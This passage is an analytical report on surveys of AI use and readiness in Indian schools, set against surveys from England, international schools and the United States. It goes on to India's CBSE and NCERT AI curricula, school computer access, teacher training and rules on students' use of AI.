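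Overrating especially distorts small categories such as the top stage. Suppose 5% of respondents work at schools that really are advanced, and all of them say so. If one in twelve of the other teachers also chose the top stage by mistake, the total would be 13%, and well over half of those teachers would be wrong. The reverse error matters much less because so few teachers work at advanced schools.

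QS I-GAUGE could check for this with its existing data by publishing how often colleagues at the same school chose the same stage or adjacent ones. If 15 of 17 teachers agreed that their school was advanced, that would be decent evidence, even though all 15 might be repeating the principal's view. If their answers were scattered across five stages, the scale would not be measuring anything about the school. A future survey could ask questions that need less judgement, such as whether the school has a written AI policy and whether the teacher used an AI tool in a lesson during the past week.

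### What a voluntary survey can show

The survey still has some value. Baker and colleagues also concluded that a volunteer sample can be a reasonable choice when the aim isn't a precise estimate for a whole population. Most of the teachers who answered were probably interested enough in AI to have thought about it. If they repeatedly mention data privacy or the lack of rules, a principal planning an AI programme should expect the same problems. An official drafting guidance could use the answers as a list of topics to cover.

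The survey is also better evidence for the 91% figure than for the 13% figure. If only half of teachers wanted limits on students' use of AI, they would have to be about ten times as likely to answer as other teachers to produce a result of 91%. A difference that large is hard to believe, especially if principals sent the link to all their staff. Most teachers at schools like these therefore probably agree with the statement, though it is a mild one. The 13% figure is much less reliable, because a true share of under 5% could produce it if the teachers it counts were three times as likely to answer as the rest.

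The share of schools at the top stage across India is probably lower than 13%, because larger schools, keen principals, missing government schools and generous self-ratings would all tend to push the survey's figure up. The "only" in the headline of PTI's story is therefore likely to be right, and advanced integration is probably rare by most definitions. But this argument depends on which errors are more likely, and it doesn't provide a national figure to replace the 13%.

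At most, the figure means that about 13% of the 1,209 teachers who answered a voluntary online survey appear to have rated their own school's use of AI as advanced and system-wide. The teachers worked at 71 Indian schools that were larger than average and probably mostly private.

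## What do other surveys show, in India and abroad?

The QS I-GAUGE school survey probably reached few government schools, and PTI's account of it gives no figures on how much teachers use AI. Other surveys fill some of those gaps. They can help show whether enthusiasm for AI is ahead of what schools have organised, but they can't be used to correct the 13% figure, because each covers a different group of people and a different topic.

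### Government-school teachers in four states

The closest complement to the QS I-GAUGE survey is the organisation JanAI's survey of 797 government-school teachers in Karnataka, Maharashtra, Uttar Pradesh and Jharkhand. According to The New Indian Express' *72 per cent of Karnataka government school teachers positive about AI* (2026), 72% felt positive about AI in education and 26% used it regularly. They mainly used it to simplify difficult concepts, come up with examples and activities, and prepare worksheets and tests. Teachers at schools without a computer laboratory often used their own phones.

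At least 46% of these teachers (72 − 26) felt positive about AI but didn't use it regularly, so many of the positive views came from teachers with limited experience of it.

The teachers' top concern was that students would become over-dependent on AI, which worried 64% of them. Among those who said AI made them personally more effective, the share was 86%. The real gap is wider than those two numbers suggest, because the 64% includes the 86% group. If half of the teachers said AI made them more effective, for example, only 42% of the other half were worried about dependence. (The group can't be larger than about 74% of the sample, or it would push the total above 64% by itself.)

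JanAI concluded that teachers find AI useful for themselves but risky for students who use it without guidance. That is a natural reading, since teachers who have used a chatbot to make worksheets know that it can also complete them quickly. But teachers who have barely used AI may have no opinion about its risks, and the tendency of respondents to agree with survey statements could also explain some of the pattern. Still, the result is more direct evidence than anything PTI reports that the same people can value AI and worry about it.

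JanAI also reports that more than half of the teachers who use AI tools said they had at some point entered a student's name, marks or photograph into one. Teachers who felt confident about protecting privacy were not necessarily more careful. In the QS I-GAUGE survey, 77% of teachers said data privacy was a worry for parents, and JanAI's finding suggests that parents would have good reason to worry. However, the question covers both typing a first name into a chatbot and uploading a child's photograph, which is more serious.

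Hardly any of the teachers feared that AI would replace them. When asked what would encourage responsible use, they named school rules, state policy, training and a specific person to turn to when something goes wrong. A school could provide the last of these without buying anything.

The survey covered only four states, though The New Indian Express calls it national and its headline presents the 72% as a figure for Karnataka alone. If Karnataka supplied a quarter of the sample, about 200 teachers, a figure for that state would have a margin of error of about six points even if the teachers were chosen at random. The newspaper doesn't explain how JanAI chose them. If JanAI found them through online groups or training courses, they were probably more comfortable with technology than their colleagues.

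JanAI plans to repeat the survey every quarter with the same teacher population and to add more states. The repeat surveys could be more useful than the first results. A sample that is too enthusiastic about AI gives a poor estimate of how many teachers use it, but it can still show whether use is rising, as long as the same sorts of people keep answering.

### Students at private schools in Delhi

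In late 2025, researchers from the Centre for Policy Research and Governance (CPRG), an Indian think tank, visited private schools in Delhi and interviewed students, rather than teachers, about what they used AI for and how often. Nearly half of the students used AI tools several times a week. Pranav Kothari presented the results at a February 2026 session, which is transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI 2.0 The Future of Learning in India* (2026).

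Kothari described these as "generative AI platforms or other AI tools", though Digital Watch's summary of the session calls them generative AI tools. Kothari's wording could include a revision app that uses AI to choose the next question, so the share who use a chatbot several times a week may be lower than half.

The students mostly used AI to look up academic information and for help with writing. Science students used it to learn concepts but rarely to do calculations or solve problems, where they found it less accurate. They were describing the tools of 2025, so this may no longer be true. Many students regularly noticed false information in the answers. They still rated AI as helpful for school and entrance examinations, and a substantial number said it had improved their results, but they preferred YouTube to AI platforms for learning.

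CPRG found slightly lower AI use among the school students than among the Delhi college students it had surveyed for a report published a year earlier. The real difference may be larger, because AI use was growing quickly and the college students had answered first.

Interviewing students in person avoids some of the self-selection of an open survey link, but students may answer less honestly. A 15-year-old who gets a chatbot to write her homework might not admit it to a stranger at her school. Kothari called private schools in Delhi "our limited sample", and they are far from typical of India's schools.

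CPRG asked students and JanAI asked teachers, and "several times a week" is more precise than "regularly", so CPRG's half and JanAI's 26% don't show that private schools use AI twice as much as government ones. Age alone could explain the gap.

### The missing national sample

*Perceptions and Pathways to AI Integration* (2025), a study by WISE (the Qatar Foundation's education initiative) and the University of Southern California, draws on surveys and interviews with more than 1,400 teachers in Qatar, Colombia, India, the Philippines and the United States about their readiness for generative AI. WISE's summary doesn't give the number of Indian teachers or separate results for them. If the teachers were split equally, there would be about 280 from each country. That is enough to learn what kinds of obstacles teachers face, especially with interviews to explain the answers, but it is a small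 sample for estimating national percentages.

None of these surveys drew a random sample of Indian schools or teachers, and no published survey on AI appears to have done so. UDISE+ could supply the list of schools, and the sample wouldn't need to be huge. If 200 randomly chosen schools each gave one reliable answer, a result of 13% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The hard part would be getting answers from the chosen schools, including those with a single teacher and no internet connection, which an interviewer might have to telephone or visit.

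### How many schools in England have a strategy?

England has much more survey evidence, which shows how much a small change in the question can change the result. *New study claims just 2% of schools in England have AI strategies* (Hale, 2026), published in June 2026 on the technology site TechRadar, reported that only 2% of English schools had formal AI strategies. The headline also quoted a description of AI as "already embedded in day-to-day teaching and learning".

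The 2% may come from *AI in schools*, a joint report by the consulting firm Accenture and Teach First, a charity that trains teachers for schools in poorer areas. They surveyed and interviewed school leaders in England and found that approaches to AI could be "fragmented, informal and highly variable". The report's web page doesn't give the 2% figure or the number of leaders surveyed.

A much larger poll produced higher figures a year earlier. Teacher Tapp, a polling company, questioned over 10,000 teachers in England in April 2025 for *Artificial advantage* (2025), a report by the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity. The Sutton Trust says Teacher Tapp weighted the answers to match the country's teachers and schools on characteristics such as age, seniority and school funding. Among private school teachers, 27% said their school had a clear, school-wide strategy for how staff use AI,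 compared with 9% of state school teachers.

In a third poll, the law firm Browne Jacobson surveyed more than 200 school leaders, and 9% said they had an agreed AI strategy. Nearly a third were developing one, according to the education magazine Tes. Together the leaders answered for about 1,650 schools, which means many of them run groups of schools.

English schools are unlikely to have abandoned their strategies between April 2025 and June 2026, so the difference between 9% and 2% probably comes from how the researchers asked. A "formal" strategy suggests a written document that the school's governors have approved. A teacher might well describe slides from a staff meeting as a clear strategy, while the head who presented them would not call them a formal one. A poll of teachers also gives more weight to large schools, which probably have more time to write plans.

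Teachers' own use of AI was much further along. The share of teachers who said they never used it fell from 41% in April 2024 to 16% a year later. Schools Week's *New digital divide emerges as private schools forge ahead on AI* reported that 62% had used it in the previous month. In the same poll, more than half of teachers said nobody at their school was clearly responsible for monitoring AI use.

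### International schools and their risk assessments

The most recent of these surveys is also the most like QS I-GAUGE's. ISC Research, which collects data on international schools, published this study of AI readiness in early December 2026 with Eblana Learning and Faria Education Group. It covered 241 school leaders in 64 countries. Prospectus' *Only 7 per cent of international schools have a formal AI risk* reports that 7% of the schools, which would be about 17, had a formal AI risk assessment and that 2% kept a register of how they used AI.

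In a risk assessment, a school writes down what could go wrong with a tool, such as a leak of pupils' data, and what it will do about it. Half of the schools had officially adopted Google's Gemini, 37% Canva's AI tools and 36% Microsoft's Copilot. Since only 7% had a formal risk assessment for AI, at least 43% had adopted Gemini without one. These schools may still have thought about the risks, or relied on checks they already ran on all new software.

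Relocate Magazine's *International schools are adopting AI faster than they can govern it* (2026) reports that ISC Research asked leaders to score their schools on nine aspects of readiness, grouped under Eblana's own standards for AI in schools. The average was 2.34 out of 5. Recruitment scored lowest, at 1.59. Staff development scored highest, at 2.72, which is below the level called "Established", which starts at 3. Only 20.3% of the schools ran compulsory, structured training in AI.

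Schools with a named AI lead averaged 2.85 and the rest averaged 2.24. The overall average was 2.34, which implies that about one school in six had a lead. The 13 schools with at least six documents on AI governance averaged 3.37. Some of the link is built into the measure, because governance was one of the things the leaders scored. Schools with money and staff to spare are also more likely to have both a lead and documents, so these averages don't show that appointing a lead or writing documents makes a school readier.

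ISC Research recruited schools openly. In a webinar invitation, *Global Readiness Study* (2026), it asked schools for ten minutes of their time, said that participation by more than 500 schools mattered, and offered participants a course on AI strategy. Fewer than 250 schools took part. The offer probably attracted schools that wanted a strategy and didn't have one, which could lower the scores. Schools proud of their AI programmes also had a reason to respond, as they did in India, and it is hard to know which effect was stronger.

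The study has two advantages over the Indian one. Leaders are more likely than classroom teachers to know what their school has in place. Reporting whether a formal risk assessment exists also takes less judgement than choosing a readiness stage.

### A weighted sample from the United States

In an online survey commissioned by IBM, the polling firm Morning Consult questioned 1,019 educators and 1,029 parents in the United States in July 2026. The educators included 626 classroom teachers, and the rest were school and district leaders, curriculum specialists and other staff. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026) is more transparent about its methods than PTI's account of the Indian surveys. It gives the wording of the questions and the number of people behind each result, and states a margin of error of three points for educators and four for classroom teachers.

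Those margins match the simple formula for a random sample, which gives 3.1 points for 1,019 people and a result of 50%, where the margin is widest. But Morning Consult weighted its results, so some people's answers count for more than others'. Weighting usually makes an estimate less precise, and the formula doesn't account for it, so the true margin is probably a little wider. Morning Consult also doesn't claim to have drawn its respondents at random. Firms like it generally recruit from volunteer online panels, so the stated margin leaves out any error from self-selection.

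In its well-documented survey, Morning Consult reports that 84% of educators had used AI tools, but it also lists 975 of the 1,019 educators, or 96%, as having used AI. Weighting could explain the difference only if each non-user counted for about four times as much as each user, which would be unusual. The two figures more likely use different definitions. For example, one may count any use of AI and the other only certain tools.

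American educators' top concerns were that students would depend on AI and that they would use it to cheat. Large majorities of Indian faculty selected the same two concerns. The American educators had these concerns even though 94% of them said they were at least somewhat familiar with AI.

Morning Consult's American survey is also relevant to the Indian figures about parents, because it asked parents directly. Parents and educators often disagreed. Among parents, 28% thought AI didn't belong in schools at present, compared with 12% of educators. Half of the educators said their students understood what AI is and how it works, but only 30% of parents said the same of their children. Most parents (77%) and educators (75%) agreed that parents should have a say in how schools use AI in the classroom. If views differ this much in India too, teachers who infer parents' concerns from their own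 will often get them wrong.

IBM and Accenture both sell AI to organisations, Accenture through its consulting, so both have an interest in the conclusion that schools need help with it. As with QS, that is a reason to treat their results with caution, but not to dismiss them. The Sutton Trust does not sell AI, and its poll also found that teachers' use of AI was well ahead of their schools' plans.

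### Four different measures

The figures that made headlines in 2026 include 13% for Indian schools, 7% for international schools and 2% for English schools. The table shows why these figures can't be used to rank the three groups.

| What the survey measured | Result | Share of whom | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | 26% regularly | Government-school teachers in four Indian states | The New Indian Express |
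| Uses AI | Nearly 50% several times a week | Private-school students in Delhi | Digital Watch |
| Uses AI | 62% in the past month | Teachers in England | Schools Week |
| Uses AI | 84% at some point | Educators in the United States | Morning Consult |
| Has a strategy | 2% | Schools in England | Hale |
| Has a strategy | 9% state, 27% private | Teachers in England | Sutton Trust |
| Has assessed the risks | 7% | International schools in 64 countries | Prospectus |
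| Has integrated AI system-wide | 13% | Probably teachers at 71 Indian schools | QS I-GAUGE, through PTI |

A school can meet any one of the last three measures without meeting the others. Teachers at a school where every department uses chatbots could fairly describe its AI use as advanced and system-wide, even if the school has no written strategy and has never assessed the risks to pupils' data. Another school might assess the risks carefully and adopt a written strategy that keeps AI away from children under 14. That school would count towards the 2% and the 7%, but its teachers would probably place it near the bottom of QS I-GAUGE's scale.

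Even the four results for "uses AI" are not comparable. A teacher who tried a chatbot once in 2024 counts towards the American 84% but not towards JanAI's 26%. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, which reports on a Gallup survey of American public-school teachers in early 2026, cites earlier research in which six in ten teachers used AI for their work and three in ten did so at least weekly. If only weekly use counts, the American figure is close to the one for Karnataka and the other three states.

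### What keeps recurring

Comparisons within a single survey are safer because the same people answered both questions under the same conditions. In England, 62% of teachers had used AI in the past month, but only 9% of state-school teachers and 27% of private-school teachers reported a clear strategy. Half of the international schools had adopted Gemini, and 7% had a formal risk assessment. JanAI found teachers using AI on their own phones at schools that had no computer laboratory. In each case, individual use is further along than institutional planning, although the surveys recruited people in different ways and in very different school systems.

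Part of that gap exists because one person can start using AI in a few minutes, while a strategy takes meetings, drafts and approval. AI use would therefore be more common than AI strategies even if schools were planning sensibly. A head teacher could also reasonably want to see what staff do with a new tool before writing rules for it.

Changes over time are better evidence that planning is slow. The share of English teachers who never used AI fell by more than half in a year. But in *State of education*, a poll by the British teaching union NEU, the share of teachers who said their school had no policy on students' use of AI stayed at 66% from 2025 to 2026. The two polls cover different years and different people, so the comparison is rough. Still, a school that was only waiting to see how staff used AI should have started writing a policy by 2026.

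Teachers' use of AI also seems to happen mostly outside lessons. JanAI's teachers used it for worksheets and examples. In England, *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026) reported Teacher Tapp's finding that 54% of teachers used AI for lesson planning and 50% for making quizzes, but only 11% used it in live lessons. Nearly every teacher at a school could use AI every week without pupils ever seeing it in class. The 13% has little to do with students if QS I-GAUGE's respondents had that kind of use in mind when they called their schools advanced.

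The third recurring finding is concern about dependence, which appears among people who use AI and like it. It is less clear whether this outranks concern about cheating. Dependence came first for JanAI's teachers, but Indian faculty selected dishonesty more often, and English school leaders in the Browne Jacobson poll named malpractice and plagiarism most often (65%). The surveys offered different options to people in different jobs. University lecturers and head teachers have to deal with cheating, which may make them think of it sooner.

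The Indian figure of 13% may leave out government schools altogether, which could make it too high for schools as a whole. In England, private-school teachers were three times as likely as state-school teachers to report a strategy, and more than twice as likely to have had formal training in AI (45% against 21%). If the three-to-one ratio also applied to advanced integration in India, and 13% were correct for aided and unaided schools, the figure would be about 4% for government schools and about 7% for all schools together. This is only an illustration, because English private schools are mostly expensive, whereas many Indian ones charge low fees and may be no better equipped for AI than nearby government schools.

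## What is India asking schools to do with AI, and can they do it?

Under its national plan, India asks schools to teach pupils about AI much more than to use it. In April 2026 the CBSE introduced a curriculum in computational thinking and AI for Classes 3 to 8, roughly ages 8 to 14. Computational thinking means breaking a problem into smaller parts and working out steps that a person or a machine could follow. In October NCERT released a 20-hour module on the same subjects for Classes 9 to 12.

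The CBSE and NCERT designed much of the material for classrooms without computers, since three in ten Indian schools don't have one.

### Puzzles first, then AI

Children in Classes 3 to 5 will study only computational thinking, despite the curriculum's title. CBSE's slides for a teachers' webinar, *Computational Thinking & Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describe these classes as having "no AI yet". Pupils spend 50 hours a year on puzzles and worksheets within their existing lessons in mathematics and The World Around Us, a subject that combines science and social studies. One of the board's sample puzzles asks for the largest four-digit number a pupil can make by taking one digit from each row and column of a grid. The grid has two 9s, and a pupil who picks the wrong one can't use digits she needs later.

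In Classes 6 to 8 the total rises to 100 hours a year, with 40 for harder puzzles, 20 for an introduction to AI and 40 for two projects. The total over all six years is 450 hours, of which 60 are lessons on AI itself, though the projects also draw on AI.

The AI lessons rely on comparisons with everyday life. Labelled data is like a pile of exercise books with pupils' names on them, while unlabelled data is like a pile without names, which the teacher has to sort by handwriting. Class 6 pupils then decide, without writing any code, which type of machine learning is involved in tasks such as grouping customers by their shopping habits. In one Class 7 project, pupils plan a week of balanced meals from data on nutrition and their own routines.

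A committee of ten wrote the curriculum, CBSE's *Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence*. Seven were academics, including two each from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras and Azim Premji University, and none is listed as a serving schoolteacher. The committee wanted lessons on ethics to help pupils notice when relying on AI becomes "cognitive over-reliance". In the higher education report, 78% of the faculty had a similar worry. Teachers who want clear limits on pupils' use of AI for homework would still need a rule in addition to these lessons.

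### The 20-hour module

NCERT released its module on 23 October 2026. According to Mehta (2026), in *NCERT Introduces 20-Hour AI Module For Classes 9 To 12*, its authors were faculty members from IIT Madras, IIT Jodhpur and NCERT itself. It assumes no earlier knowledge of AI and has five units:

1. **AI in everyday life.** Pupils look at phone keyboards that predict words and apps that recommend music. They compare this with how people recognise patterns, for example when they spot a friend in a crowded canteen.
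2. **How machines learn.** Pupils train an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, to identify everyday objects. They then try to make it fail, to see how much depends on the examples it learned from.
3. **When AI gets it wrong.** This unit covers misinformation, deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) and the false statements that chatbots make with confidence. Pupils learn a five-step method for checking information before they trust or share it.
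4. **Data privacy and responsible use.** Pupils read the privacy policies of apps they use and learn about India's data protection law of 2023. The module warns them never to give an AI tool their passwords or their national identity and tax numbers.
5. **Modern AI tools.** The last unit, as Hindustan Times' *NCERT releases AI module for Classes 9 to 12* (2026) lists it, is about using current AI tools.

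The fourth unit would also suit the many teachers in JanAI's survey who had given pupils' details to an AI tool.

NCERT says schools can run the activities "with or without digital devices", according to The New Indian Express's *NCERT introduces module on Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence for grades 9-12* (2026). This is easy to imagine for some units, but harder for the second, where training a real classifier takes at least a phone or a laptop, and for the fifth.

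### What is compulsory, and for whom?

Press reports differ on whether schools have to teach the module. PTI wrote that Classes 9 to 12 "will now study" it, in a report Nagaland Post published as *NCERT introduces 20-hour AI module to protect personal data for classes 9-12* (2026). The Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam (2026) said in its headline that studying AI is now compulsory in CBSE schools. But the passages of NCERT's release that The New Indian Express quotes describe the module and do not require schools to teach it.

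Any obligation comes from the CBSE. In a circular of 9 April, *Students’ and Teachers’ Resource books for course on Computational Thinking* (2026), the board told its schools that NCERT would supply modules for Classes 9 to 12 in 2026–27. These are to be taught for internal assessment, which means the school awards the marks and there is no board examination. CBSE schools are therefore expected to teach the modules, and Madhyamam's headline is roughly right about them.

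If the October module is the one the CBSE meant, it arrived more than halfway through the school year, which began in April. In the same circular, the CBSE ended its older AI courses for Class 9, so pupils who started that class in 2026 may have gone six months without either the old course or the new one.

The board's wording varies on how binding the curriculum is for Classes 3 to 8. On 1 April the CBSE (2026) "advised" all its schools to take the steps needed to implement it, and eight days later wrote that the curriculum "mandates" AI, ethics and learning without computers. Because the board controls schools' affiliation, its advice is closer to an instruction than a suggestion. But it also calls the hours indicative and lets schools adjust them, neither circular mentions a penalty, and there is no public examination at this age. A school that did a few puzzles each month could probably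 claim to be following the curriculum.

A firmer requirement is due in 2027, when the subject will become mandatory in Class 9, with the first board examinations expected in 2029, according to Free Press Journal's *CBSE Unveils New Curriculum For Classes 9–10 From 2026–27*. The dates fit because pupils who enter Class 9 in April 2027 will sit their Class 10 examinations in early 2029. The board's chairman, Rahul Singh, said the Class 9 textbooks were almost ready and would be introduced in 2027–28, according to Rediff's *AI, 3-Language Rule in CBSE Curriculum* (2026).

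| Classes | What CBSE schools should teach | From | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | Computational thinking, 50 hours a year | 2026–27 | Expected, with flexible hours |
| 6–8 | Computational thinking, AI and projects, 100 hours a year | 2026–27 | Expected, with flexible hours |
| 9–12 | NCERT's module, 20 hours in all | 2026–27 | Expected, for internal assessment |
| 9 | A subject with its own textbook | 2027–28 | Compulsory |
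| 10 | The same subject, with a board examination | 2028–29 | Compulsory |

All of this applies only to CBSE schools. The board has roughly 30,000, about one in fifty of India's schools, so what it calls a "unified national curriculum" is an ambition. The CBSE also sent its April circular to the bodies that run central government schools and to the education authorities of some states and territories, including Delhi, Sikkim and Andhra Pradesh, and asked them to pass it on. Uttar Pradesh, Maharashtra, Bihar and West Bengal, the four most populous states, are not on the list. In schools under those states' boards, the state or the head teacher decides whether to use NCERT's module.

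Some states have their own plans. A panel at a February 2026 summit in Delhi mentioned Andhra Pradesh, Assam and Tamil Nadu, according to Digital Watch's *AI 2.0 Reimagining Indian education system* (2026).

### How many schools have computers?

The government's Press Information Bureau, citing the UDISE+ database, reports that 69.9% of schools had computers in 2025–26 and 67.4% had an internet connection. That leaves about 440,000 schools without a computer and 480,000 without a connection.

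Shankar IAS Parliament's *UDISE+ Report, 2025-26* (2026) explains that schools upload the data themselves, voluntarily. The figures also don't show how many computers each school has, so a school presumably counts even if its one computer is in the head teacher's office and no pupil ever uses it. For 2024–25, CrackitToday's *UDISE+ 2024-25 report*, a summary for people preparing for competitive examinations, gives 65% of schools with computers and 58% with functional ones.

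The available figures by type of school are also from 2024–25. CrackitToday gives national figures for internet access, and ThePrint gives figures for computers in two large states.

| 2024–25 | Government schools | Private schools |
|---|---|---|
| Internet, all India | 58.6% | 77.1% |
| Computers, Bihar | 16.5% | 72% |
| Computers, West Bengal | 21.3% | 53.3% |

In Bihar, a private school was more than four times as likely as a government school to have a computer. The national gap in internet access is much smaller, so a national average doesn't show how little equipment government schools have in the worst-equipped states.

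At the February summit, education ministry official Ananda Vishnu Patil said that only 400,000 of India's 1.5 million schools had computers, according to Digital Watch. That is 27%, far below the 65% in the government's own database at the time.

The most likely explanation is that he was counting computer rooms. Elsewhere, Digital Watch's account of the session gives the same figure, 400,000, as the number of schools with "ICT labs", which are rooms equipped for teaching with computers. A school can own a computer without having such a room, so both figures can be right. Broken machines would not explain the gap, because even if only 58% of the schools with computers had working ones, about 550,000 schools would still have had a working computer.

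If the 400,000 is a count of computer rooms, around 600,000 schools have at least one computer but no room where a class can use computers. The 27% figure would then be more useful than the 70% figure for teaching. A head teacher can do the school's paperwork on one laptop, but in a class of 40, most pupils would have to learn to test an image classifier by watching someone else use it.

### Who is training the teachers?

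The CBSE announced the curriculum on 1 April, at the start of the school year in which it was to take effect. Handbooks followed on 9 April. On 27 April, CBSE's *Webinar regarding Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) invited teachers to an online session at four o'clock the next afternoon and asked head teachers to encourage their staff to attend.

In practice, schools had a little longer. The ministry's top schools official, Sanjay Kumar, said in May that teachers would train over the summer break and start teaching the new subjects when schools reopened, according to News On AIR's *NCERT & CBSE jointly introduced computational thinking and AI curriculum* (2026).

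The training listed in the CBSE slides includes the board's one-day regional workshops, which count as six hours, and day-long district meetings where teachers share good practice. "Lead schools" organise half-day talks by experts, worth three hours, and teachers can watch programmes on an educational television channel. Schools are also supposed to hold their own workshops, according to Free Press Journal's *CBSE To Implement ‘Computational Thinking & AI’ Curriculum For Classes 3–8* (2026). The 86% of teachers who told QS I-GAUGE that their school was prepared to offer organised training may have had this kind of training in mind.

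A teacher who attended one regional workshop, one district meeting and one talk would have 15 hours of training. That may be plenty for a mathematics teacher adding some puzzles to a chapter she already knows, especially as the teacher's handbook has worked solutions. It is much less adequate for the computer teacher in Classes 6 to 8, who leads 60 hours a year of AI lessons and projects. Some of these teachers will already know the material, but others were hired to teach typing and spreadsheets.

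Neither the CBSE nor the ministry appears to have published how many teachers have completed any of this training. The board should be able to produce a number, because it counts the hours towards teachers' professional development. The government also offers free AI courses, including YUVA AI for All, which is available in 11 languages and aims to reach 10 million people, according to PIB's *Guinness Record Marks India’s AI Resolve* (2026). That target covers the whole population and doesn't show how many teachers have taken the course.

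The amount of teacher training needed depends heavily on who is included. If each of the CBSE's 30,000 or so schools sent two teachers to a one-day workshop, in groups of 100, the board would need to hold about 600 workshops, which it could do within a year. Reaching all of India's 10.3 million teachers in the same way would take more than 100,000 workshops.

### A school without a computer room

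The education department of Arunachal Pradesh, a north-eastern state, received the CBSE's circulars. A CBSE-affiliated government secondary school in the state's hills might have no computer room, a broken office laptop and an unreliable mobile signal. If one science teacher there agreed to teach NCERT's 20-hour module to the 40 pupils in Class 9, she would need 30 lessons of 40 minutes, which would take 15 weeks at two lessons a week. Starting at the beginning of November, she would finish in mid-February if nothing went wrong.

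The first unit is mainly discussion. For the second, the teacher could have a pupil play the machine. (The activities here are illustrations and don't come from NCERT's text.) The pupil leaves the room while the class agrees on a category, such as "cup", then returns to see ten drawings, each labelled "cup" or "not a cup". All the cups have handles. When the teacher holds up a steel tumbler, which has no handle, the pupil says it isn't a cup, and the class can work out that the examples misled him. The image classifier exercise teaches the same lesson, but some pupils may understand it better this way than on a screen.

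For the third unit, the teacher writes a confidently worded but false paragraph about a local river on the board, and pupils check it against a textbook and with their grandparents. For the fourth, they read a printed privacy policy. The fifth is the weakest, because she has to either show a chatbot on her own phone when there is a signal or hand out printed examples of its answers.

By February the pupils know why a chatbot can be wrong and what they should never type into one. But if QS I-GAUGE asked their teacher how far the school had integrated AI, she would have to say that no pupil uses it, no other teacher uses it for lessons, and the office keeps its records on paper. She would probably choose "awareness", the second-lowest of the seven stages, or even "no readiness".

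A private school in Delhi, by contrast, might score near the top because its staff use AI for timetables, marking and messages to parents, even if nobody has taught the pupils how the software makes mistakes. Most of the national plan is about what pupils understand, so a low score is poor evidence that a school is failing to do what the government asks.

But a pupil who has learned about chatbots only on paper hasn't experienced how persuasive a fluent wrong answer can be, and may be less careful when she meets one. Schools also can't teach the curriculum for the younger classes entirely on paper. The CBSE told teachers in April that it was "largely unplugged", but it includes block-based coding for Classes 3 to 5 and the use of computers for research and data analysis in Classes 6 to 8. The school in Arunachal Pradesh could cover the NCERT module imperfectly, but its middle classes could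 not meet all of the CBSE's goals for them.

### Should schools start now or wait?

The CBSE argues in its slides for starting early because pupils already use AI on their phones and for homework, with little idea of how it works or how to use it well. The slides also list other countries with plans, such as the United Arab Emirates, which made AI mandatory in government schools from 2025–26. That comparison is less persuasive, because the Emirates are far richer than India and have a tiny fraction as many schools.

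The stronger reason to start early is inequality. Many of the private-school students whom CPRG interviewed in Delhi already use AI regularly, and they can presumably ask a parent or tutor for help. If India waits until every school is equipped, these students will keep learning about AI while poorer children don't. The wait could also be long. The share of schools with computers rose from 57.2% in 2023–24, according to ThePrint, to 69.9% two years later. At that pace it would take nearly five more years to reach every school, by which time a child now in Class 3 would be in Class 8. The last schools will probably be the hardest to equip.

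The case for waiting is that a new subject takes time and money from schools that lack more basic things. A pupil who struggles to read gets little from a puzzle with three written clues. Aditi Nanda of Intel argued at the February summit that pupils in small towns and villages are held back mainly by being taught in English, not by an inability to understand mathematics or physics, according to Digital Watch. For these pupils, a new subject taught in English would add to the problem. Teachers would also have less time to prepare other lessons. A shared curriculum can also widen inequality if only well-equipped schools teach it well.

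Critics have also objected to the CBSE's approach. *CBSE's AI curriculum* (2026), Vision IAS's summary of an April newspaper commentary, has "lofty goals, little clarity" in its title. The two wordings in the board's April circulars partly support that complaint. Singh has said that the syllabus must be uniform but that the board is "mindful of ground realities", according to Free Press Journal.

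The objection about basic skills is weakest for Classes 3 to 5, where the new material is mostly mathematical reasoning, such as spotting patterns, and the CBSE adds no extra periods. Pupils learn mathematics from it even if they never use AI. The objection is also fairly weak for NCERT's module, because twenty hours is a small part of a school year and a 15-year-old with a phone needs to know about deepfakes and privacy even if her school has no laboratory.

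The objection is strongest for the examination planned for 2029. Until then, a badly taught AI lesson only wastes a few hours of a pupil's time, but after that it could lower her marks in a public examination that she shares with pupils from much better-equipped schools. The CBSE could reduce the unfairness by setting an examination that doesn't need a computer, as it already promises for assessment in Classes 3 to 8. It could also publish the number of trained teachers before making the subject compulsory in April 2027, so that schools and parents can judge whether it is ready.

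## What would clear rules for student use contain?

Public bodies in India have set firm rules for AI in examinations but hardly any for homework and projects, so the 91% of teachers who want clear limits are mostly asking for something new. A school that writes its own rules can borrow a good deal from foreign examination boards, and it will soon have to comply with a new law on children's data.

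### The rules India already has

CBSE officials said in February 2023 that candidates could not use ChatGPT in the board examinations, where phones were already banned. The board appears to have published no rule on AI in homework or projects. Its nearest guidance is a 2017 circular on "responsible digital behaviour", which covers cyberbullying, online harassment and the safe use of social media, according to CBSE's *Draft Reply of Rajya Sabha Unstarred Question No. 2238* (2026).

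Projects matter because schools themselves award 20 of the 100 marks in most Class 10 CBSE subjects, partly for pupils' portfolios. A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote a portfolio can cite general principles of honesty but no CBSE rule about AI.

The central government had issued no official guidelines on AI tools in schools when ThePrint reported on how pupils use them. In July 2025 a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, asked whether India needed a policy framework to regulate AI in education. The ministry's written reply, in the Lok Sabha's *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Higher Education* (2025), opened with the National Education Policy's plans to teach AI as a subject, which is separate from regulating its use in education.

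The Council for the Indian School Certificate Examinations (CISCE) and the state boards also appear to have no published rules on AI in schoolwork. In September, *Uttar Pradesh to Form AI Policy for Universities* (Chundawat, 2026) reported that the state plans a policy on the safe use of AI, but it is for universities.

Pupils at schools that use foreign boards have much clearer instructions, though most of these schools are expensive. The International Baccalaureate allows AI but doesn't treat its output as the pupil's own work, so pupils must cite it like any other source. The *Academic Integrity Policy* (2026) of AICS, a Dutch school that follows the International Baccalaureate's guidance, states the rule in those terms. Cambridge International, a British board with schools in India, has its own rules on coursework.

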